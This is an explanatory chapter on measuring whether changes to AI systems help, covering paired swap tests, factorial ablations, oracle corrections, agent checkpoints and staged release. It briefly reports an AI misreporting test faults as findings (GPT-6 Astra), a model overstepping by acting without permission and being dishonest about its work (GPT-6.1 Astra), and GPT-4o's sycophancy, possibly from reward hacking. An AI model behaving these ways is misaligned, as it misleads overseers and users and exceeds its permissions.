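Some runs will crash, and the team should decide how to count them before it sees the results. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a security agent's instructions and had seven crashes in 276 runs, five of them with the same version. They left the affected pairs of runs out of the main comparison and checked that their conclusion would hold whether those five runs were counted as successes or failures. Excluding those pairs was reasonable because the fault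 was in the testing software. If a new part causes the crashes, they should count as failures, since users would experience them too.

Faults in the test can also look like findings about the system. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Hong and colleagues, it set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

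### Counting repairs and breakages

Suppose the company runs both versions on 400 questions and gets these results:

| | Right with new retriever | Wrong with new retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Right with old retriever | 220 | 60 |
| Wrong with old retriever | 40 | 80 |

The new retriever repaired 40 answers and broke 60, so the score fell from 70% to 65%. The other 300 questions came out the same both times, so they favour neither retriever. If the retrievers were equally good, each of the 100 changed answers would be as likely to be a repair as a breakage, like a coin toss. *McNemar's exact test* calculates how often 100 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40:

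*p* = 2 × (probability of 40 or fewer heads in 100 tosses) ≈ 0.057

The result suggests that the new retriever does harm, but its *p*-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. It doesn't show that the change is harmless either, since the data are compatible with a loss of anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points. This evidence gives the company no reason to install the retriever. A firmer answer would take more questions: if the retriever truly repairs 10% of answers and breaks 15%, about 780 questions would give an 80% chance of a *p*-value below 0.05. The company should choose the number in advance, because adding a few questions at a time until *p* drops below 0.05 will eventually make many harmless parts look harmful.

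Comparing only the two percentages, as if they came from different sets of questions, would give a *p* of about 0.13 and ignore much of the evidence. The net change also doesn't show how consistent the effect is. A part that repaired nothing and broke 20 answers would lower the score by the same five points, but a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500,000 tests.

The team should also read the changed answers, since the 40 corrections may be trivial and the 60 new errors serious. If many of the new errors concern one topic, such as returns, the cause may be easy to fix.

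Some answers break by chance rather than because of the new part. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and agents vary even more. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of 400 tasks, two runs of that agent will differ on about 128 of them, with about 64 apparent repairs and 64 apparent breakages. Unlike McNemar's test, a list of broken tasks doesn't account for this variation. To find out which breakages are real, the team can run both versions several more times on every task whose result changed, and compare only the new results. Rerunning only the new version on the tasks it failed would be misleading, because it would pass some of them by luck.

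A team switching to a cheaper model may only need evidence that the system will be no worse. For example, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra on its index at about 15% of the cost per task. A high *p* isn't enough to show that the system will be no worse after such a switch. If 50 of 400 answers improve and 50 get worse, the measured change is zero, but the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. With only 20 of each, it is about three points. The team should decide beforehand how large a loss the saving would justify, then run enough tasks to rule out a larger one.

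### Retuning before giving up

Part of a fall in the score may disappear once the team retrains or retunes the downstream parts, as in the earlier ten-case example. The team should use one set of questions for tuning and another for testing, and put the same effort into tuning the system with the old part. Otherwise it may credit the new part with an improvement that came from the tuning. In the company's case, the results might look like this:

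| | Original prompt | Prompt retuned for that retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 70% | 72% |
| New retriever | 65% | 73% |

Retuning the prompt raised the score by eight points with the new retriever and two with the old one, so most of the original loss came from a mismatch between the new retriever and the old prompt. Installing the new retriever with its retuned prompt would raise the score from 70% to 73%, but the company could get two of those three points by keeping the old retriever and retuning its prompt. The remaining point is well within the margin of error for 400 questions, so it would hardly justify the cost of replacing the retriever.

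If the score had stayed near 65%, the loss would look more lasting, though only under the conditions the team tried.

### Changing two parts at once

Teams often replace several parts in one release. Comparing the old system with the new one shows whether the changes help overall, but not which ones to keep.

The Remote Labor Index, for example, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rise from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for one using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer agents also had stronger harnesses, so these figures don't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

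To separate two changes, the team has to test all four combinations. Suppose the company is also considering a new generator:

| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 70% | 74% |
| New retriever | 65% | 76% |

The company can calculate the interaction in the same way as for two agents' prompts:

interaction = both − retriever only − generator only + neither = 76 − 65 − 74 + 70 = 7

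The new retriever lowers the system's score by five points with the old generator but raises it by two with the new one. If the company tested the retriever alone and rejected it, it would miss the best combination. If it tested only the two changes together, it would see a six-point gain but not learn that the new generator alone adds four points.

An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four scores instead of two. If those errors are independent and equally large, measuring the interaction with the same precision takes about twice as many tasks. For a single decision, the company can skip this calculation and choose the combination with the highest score. It should then retest that combination on new questions, as with the best of several prompts. The interaction is more useful for deciding whether the company can test these parts separately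 in future, which is also the purpose of the $80 test of agents' prompts.

When a system has more parts, a team can test a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. Levy and colleagues studied eight stages of a retrieval system with 30,720 combinations, and estimated that running them all would cost about $600,000 in model fees alone. They designed a small subset to show the effects of single parts and pairs, and ran 167 of its combinations. The whole study, including further experiments, cost about $5,200.

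In one study, gains in retrieval often overlapped. Three changes that each raised nDCG when tested alone should together have raised it by 47%, but the complete system that included them improved by only 17%. Reranking, for example, already did some of the same filtering as another of the changes. The complete system also differed from the starting point in other ways, so overlap may not explain the whole shortfall.

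The results were different for *faithfulness*, which measures how well the retrieved passages support the claims in an answer. Testing the changes separately predicted a 28% gain, and the best complete system gained 32%. Some pairs still interacted. Combining a part that drafted and checked several answers with a step that split the question into smaller ones gave a score 4.7 points higher than their separate effects predicted. Combining the same part with a step that broadened the search gave a score 4.1 points lower than predicted.

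Levy and colleagues had predicted that interactions between pairs of parts would explain at least a fifth of the variation in faithfulness, but they explained less. The study therefore supports testing combinations before release, but not the assumption that parts usually interfere with each other. Its tests of answers used at most 200 questions each, so the figures for individual pairs are uncertain.

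### Replacing a part's output with a perfect one

The driving and speech experiments replaced a part's output with correct answers, taken from recordings or transcripts, and so showed how much improving that part could help the whole system. If correct answers aren't already available, people can write them.

Nushi and colleagues did this in 2017 for a system that captioned photographs. A detector listed words for what it identified in the picture, such as objects and activities. A language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture. A reranker then compared the captions with the picture and chose one.

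The researchers took 1,000 photographs and paid online workers to correct each part's output. They fed the corrections back into the system, let the later parts run as usual, and asked workers to rate the final captions. They counted a caption as satisfactory if most raters gave it at least four out of five.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain | Cost of corrections |
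|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% | – | – |
| Detector's words | 68.0% | 18% | $450 |
| Language model's captions | 59.3% | 3% | $900 |
| Reranker's choice | 73.6% | 27% | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% | $1,600 |

Improving the reranker would help more than improving the detector, the opposite of what the system's designers had assumed. Rating the captions cost another $250, which brought the total to $1,850. That was probably far less than building a better detector and then discovering that the reranker was the greater problem.

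Correcting the words could also make a caption worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". When workers removed that word, the language model wrote a less accurate caption, about a person, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Across all the photographs, correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but Nushi and colleagues found cases where the language model couldn't form a sensible sentence from the corrected activities.

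Some corrections came closer to perfect than others, which affects the ranking of the parts. Workers correcting the language model could remove captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, but could not write better ones. The 3% gain is therefore weak evidence of what a much better language model would have achieved. Workers correcting the reranker could choose only from its top ten captions, and for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found none that fitted. The reranker's correction also had an advantage, because workers chose the captions they liked and similar people then rated them.

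The captioning system is long out of date, but the method works for any part whose output people can read and correct. The result holds only while the other parts stay the same. If they have adapted to the old part's mistakes, as in the teddy-bear case, correcting those mistakes may barely improve the system until the team retunes the other parts. Since no real replacement will be perfect, Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the corrections. If correcting a random half of the detector's mistakes hardly changed the captions, a detector with half as many mistakes would probably not be worth the effort.

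### Finding out where an agent fails

A whole-system score can be accurate and still lead a team to fix the wrong part. Shao and colleagues gave agents a task meant to test whether they could remember information for later use. An agent had to explore a small simulated network, find a value in a configuration file, complete 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value to reach its goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 runs, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in five. A team that saw only these scores would probably conclude that Flash has trouble remembering the value.

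The researchers had also recorded *checkpoints*, points at which the agent's record showed a particular kind of progress. Flash had found the value in only six runs and succeeded in five of them. In nine of its ten failures, it never found the value it needed to remember, so a better memory could have prevented at most one failure.

In the records, Flash appeared to keep trying to log in to one service when it should have been reading web pages on the others. To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues gave the agent either a hint about which services were which or an equally long message with no useful information. On 87 matched tasks, Flash found the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint, compared with 65.5% with the other message. The results differed on 32 of these tasks, and the hint did better on 29 of them.

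They then repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the same hint lowered the share of runs that found the value from 98.9% to 79.1%. Task completion also fell, from 44.0% to 30.8%, with 14 tasks repaired and 26 broken, though this drop isn't conclusive with only 91 tasks (*p* = 0.08). The newer model also failed at a different stage. When it found the value, it completed the task only 36% of the time, compared with 98% for the older model, and the experiment doesn't show why. A team that upgrades its model should therefore check again where the system fails and retest any instructions it wrote for the old model.

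A pilot in the same study shows how very small tests can mislead. With five tasks, the agent found the value four times after the uninformative message and twice with no message, which made it look as if any interruption helped. In the larger study, it found the value in 55 of 85 runs with the message and 62 of 85 without it.

### Grading errors and cost

Grading errors can hide a real change. Suppose an automated grader marks 10% of the company's answers wrongly, at random. The counts would rise from 60 breakages and 40 repairs to about 76 and 60, because the errors create false changes in both directions. The measured loss would shrink from five points to four, and *p* would rise from 0.057 to about 0.2.

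Errors that favour one version are worse, because adding more questions won't remove them. If a grader likes long answers, a part that makes answers longer will seem to help. People should therefore regrade the changed answers and a sample of the unchanged ones, without knowing which version produced them. Agreement between automated graders can be modest. When Levy and colleagues asked a second model to grade 220 of their examples with the same instructions, its scores correlated with the first model's at only 0.44. In another check, replacing the grader changed the faithfulness scores but left the four main systems in the same order, so the comparison was more reliable than the scores.

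Whole-system tests also take time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* estimates that the model takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At 40 minutes each, running 400 tasks with two versions of a system would take about 533 hours of agent time. Running many tasks at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost.

A team can save money by dropping the easiest and hardest tasks, as in Ndzomga's method for ranking agents. In a swap test, it is risky to drop every task that the old system always completes, because the new system may fail some of them, and those are the breakages the team most needs to find. Running a random sample of those tasks could still catch some breakages at a lower cost.

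### Two models with similar benchmark scores

Recent tests at Epoch AI show how much comparing outcomes can add to what benchmark scores show. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was a record according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra later roughly matched that score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how both models and four others did on Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

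In the October round, by contrast, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, but both models had scored 65% on the work tasks. In both rounds, the index was a poor guide to how these two leading models differed on this kind of work.

In October, GPT-6.2 Astra also had the same average as its predecessor, although Artificial Analysis measured a five-point gain on its own index. That gain may not have carried over to these tasks, but the tasks may also have changed between rounds. Only running both models on the same tasks would show which explanation is right.

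The October round had only 11 tasks, all counted equally, so a 17-point gap could come from two tasks that one model did almost perfectly and the other almost entirely failed. The tasks also come from a single research organisation. The gap is a good reason for Epoch to prefer Fable 5.2 for its own work, but a company that answers customers' questions would still need to compare the two models on those questions.

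## Releasing a change to users

A swap test on past requests can't show how people will respond to the new version. They may trust it when they shouldn't, or prefer it for reasons that don't benefit them. The organisation using the system may also be unable to use the extra work it produces. Teams mostly learn about these effects after release, so they need to release changes in a way that limits the harm and lets them catch it early.

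### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

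OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to a model's training separately, then combines them. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The ratings probably added to the flattery, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

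OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it doesn't establish that the changes did harm only in combination. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, so a change that increased it could still have looked beneficial by itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to one change, which put too much weight on conversations that users had liked. If that is right, the main cause was reward hacking, and testing that change alone for flattery might have caught the problem. Training the model again with one change removed at a time would help settle the question, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this in either of its accounts.

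The offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good, as did the live trial, which gave the new version to a small number of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off, but there were no other warnings.

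Accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag flattery and that some were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

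The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. That version was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

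The live trial had tested the whole system with real users, so OpenAI's mistake was not relying on component scores. It had measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when trial results are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes and their known limitations.

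OpenAI has since held back a model over its behaviour. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead without asking permission.

### When users have learned what to trust

An update can also do harm without changing the system's manner if the new version makes mistakes in new places. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor using a program that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor continues to trust its predictions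 for them.

They measure how far an update preserves what users could rely on:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. In the 400-question swap test described earlier, the system answered 280 questions correctly with the old retriever and 220 of those correctly with the new one, so the new retriever's compatibility was 0.79.

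To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which they judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI. Players earned four cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice also earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

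After 75 of the 150 rounds, some players received an AI that was 85% accurate, while others kept the 80% version. Players who received the update did better than those who didn't if the new AI made no new errors, but worse if it made errors in new places. The second result is a reversal in which the downstream part is a person. The losses shrank as players learned where the new errors were.

The damage can be much larger than the benefit because of the payoffs. Suppose 100 objects include 20 blue squares, and the old AI is wrong about only those. A player who accepts its advice on everything else earns 80 × 4 cents, or $3.20. The new AI is right about blue squares but wrong about 15 red circles. If the player keeps the old habit, 65 right answers earn $2.60 and 15 wrong ones cost $2.40, leaving 20 cents. Once the player learns the new pattern, they earn $3.40. The update therefore raises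 earnings by 20 cents after the player adapts, but can lower them by $3 until then.

The penalties in the game were deliberately harsh, and players couldn't judge an object themselves. A doctor who knows the patient would catch some of the new errors, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to other settings.

Ordinary retraining can produce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of model to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was better in all six cases, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. Since 200 examples is very few, two well-trained versions of a product would probably agree more often.

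A developer can reduce new errors by adding a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible. The first gains in compatibility reduce accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility can reduce it a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) found that adapting the update to each user can improve this trade-off, though the benefit varied greatly between users.

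Later studies of how people respond to updates found smaller effects. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War, using either an old face-recognition model or a more accurate new one. People did somewhat better with the new model, finding 62.6% of the available matches, compared with 56.1% with the old one. About 81% of the matches they chose were correct with either model.

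But each person did only eight searches, with a randomly chosen model each time, so people had little time to form habits that an update could break. The study is more informative about whether people notice an update. When asked whether the model had changed since the previous search, they were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Users who don't know that a model has changed have little reason to check whether they should still trust it in the same cases.

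In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed only the explanations that an AI gave for its advice on poisonous mushrooms and risky loans. People noticed the change, and on loans, where they had some knowledge of their own, it affected how much they said they trusted the AI. There was no reliable evidence that it changed how often they followed the advice. Users' stated trust in a new version is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use it.

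### More code, but few more releases

An improvement can also lose much of its value in the work that people do afterwards. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers with the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved changes to their code 180% more often, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

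The gap between 180% and 30% is slightly misleading. In the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood notes that the researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because these agents can't release software directly. Excluding these agents, coding activity rose by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 30%.

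This is weak transfer. Both scores rose, so it isn't a reversal, and 30% more releases is a substantial gain. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate that human effort and AI output are poor substitutes, with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25. In a simplified version of one stage of their model, giving the two equal weight,

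output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, so does output. Tripling the code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A company in that position would gain more by speeding up reviews than by buying a better coding model.

The study can't measure the quality of a release directly, so it could miss an improvement if each release now contains more or better features. It also leaves out software that companies build for their own use. But the number of new apps in four large marketplaces grew, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not. That comparison covers whole markets, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of AI, but it suggests that even counting releases may overstate the benefit to users.

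### Eleven days without an alarm

Even a large drop in quality can go unnoticed when nobody is measuring the answers. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a retrieval system whose F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Rebuilding the search index had changed how the system scaled its embeddings, and 40% of the top results were now irrelevant. The generator still wrote fluent answers, each part passed its own checks, and nobody noticed the problem for 11 days.

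This may not have happened to a real system. Paul and Nandy tell the story in their introduction without naming the system, giving a source or explicitly including it among the 150 incidents they analyse. They also report a similar case from an anonymous company. A scheduled job rebuilt an index with a new embedding model, but the system kept using the old model to process questions. It answered from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

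The checks that passed in the 11-day story covered speed, error rates and whether each part was running. None measured quality, so this isn't an example of a good component score hiding a bad system score. The retriever returned so many irrelevant results that a daily test of its precision would probably have caught the fault, as would a daily test of the whole system on questions with known answers.

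In the incidents that Paul and Nandy collected, silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. They also tried automatic checks between the parts of a test system. One check measured how closely the retrieved documents matched the question, and another measured whether the answer agreed with the documents. Together, the checks caught 73% of silent failures and typically added 120 milliseconds to a request. The minimum matching score set for one embedding model may be wrong for another, so the team has to reset that minimum whenever it changes the retriever.

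### Releasing in stages

The company with the customer-service assistant can release its new retriever in stages. In *shadow running*, the new version receives real requests alongside the old one, but customers see only the old version's answers. This can reveal crashes, delays, high costs and kinds of question missing from the test set. The company must block the new version from taking real actions, or a customer might get two refunds. Shadow running is also an open-loop test, because the customer's next message is always a reply to the old version.

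In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested staged release on simulated robot skills. Shadow running revealed 40% of the regressions that were "invisible to sandbox evaluation alone". When they installed every new skill at once, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With staged release, it completed 67.4% of its tasks and had no unsafe activations. The completion rate was lower because staged release kept out or delayed some skills that would have helped.

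The next stage is to give the new version to a small share of customers, which limits how many people a serious fault can reach but is a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose the assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day and the new version gets 1% of them. If a fault affects one conversation in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it won't occur on the first day. The company would need about 3,000 conversations, or six days, for a 95% chance of the fault occurring at least once, and someone would still have to recognise it.

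If nothing goes wrong, the company can run a live comparison, usually called an *A/B test*, that randomly assigns customers to the two versions. Each customer should keep the same version throughout, so habits have time to form. Because no request gets both answers, the company can't count repairs and breakages, and it needs far more data than for a swap test. It would need about 8,000 customers on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 72% in the share of problems solved. It should measure whether customers had to contact the company again, as well as how they rated the answer.

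After the full release, the company still has to monitor outcomes, because customers' questions, the help pages and any model it rents can change. Besides running the daily test questions, staff can read a random sample of conversations and track complaints by topic. Separating complaints by topic matters because an average may hide a new fault that affects only, for example, customers returning a product.

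The company also needs a way to restore the old version and should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback. It has to keep the old prompt, index and settings as well as the old model, and practise the switch. In tests by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases where a skill's behaviour drifted after activation. Rollback can't recover a refund paid by mistake, and it can disrupt customers who have learned to rely on the new version.

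### Harm that takes longer than the trial

A short live trial is more likely to detect benefits that appear quickly, such as a pleasant answer, than harm that builds up over weeks of use. In the trial of GPT-4o, OpenAI treated users coming back daily as a good sign. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. Even so, a rise in daily use isn't evidence that an update is good for people.

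Serious harm may also be too rare for a trial to detect. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people across ChatGPT, but only about 70 in a trial group of 100,000. If an update increased the number by a quarter, the group would include about 88 such users instead of 70, a difference that chance could easily produce.

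A developer who can name a possible harm should test for it directly before release, including in long conversations. Anthropic, for example, developed a test for flattery in 2022. To find harms that nobody has thought of, the developer can keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for several months after everyone else has moved, and compare the two groups' complaints, cancellations and interviews. This delays any benefit to the group on the old version, so if the new version is clearly safer, the developer should end the comparison early and move them too.
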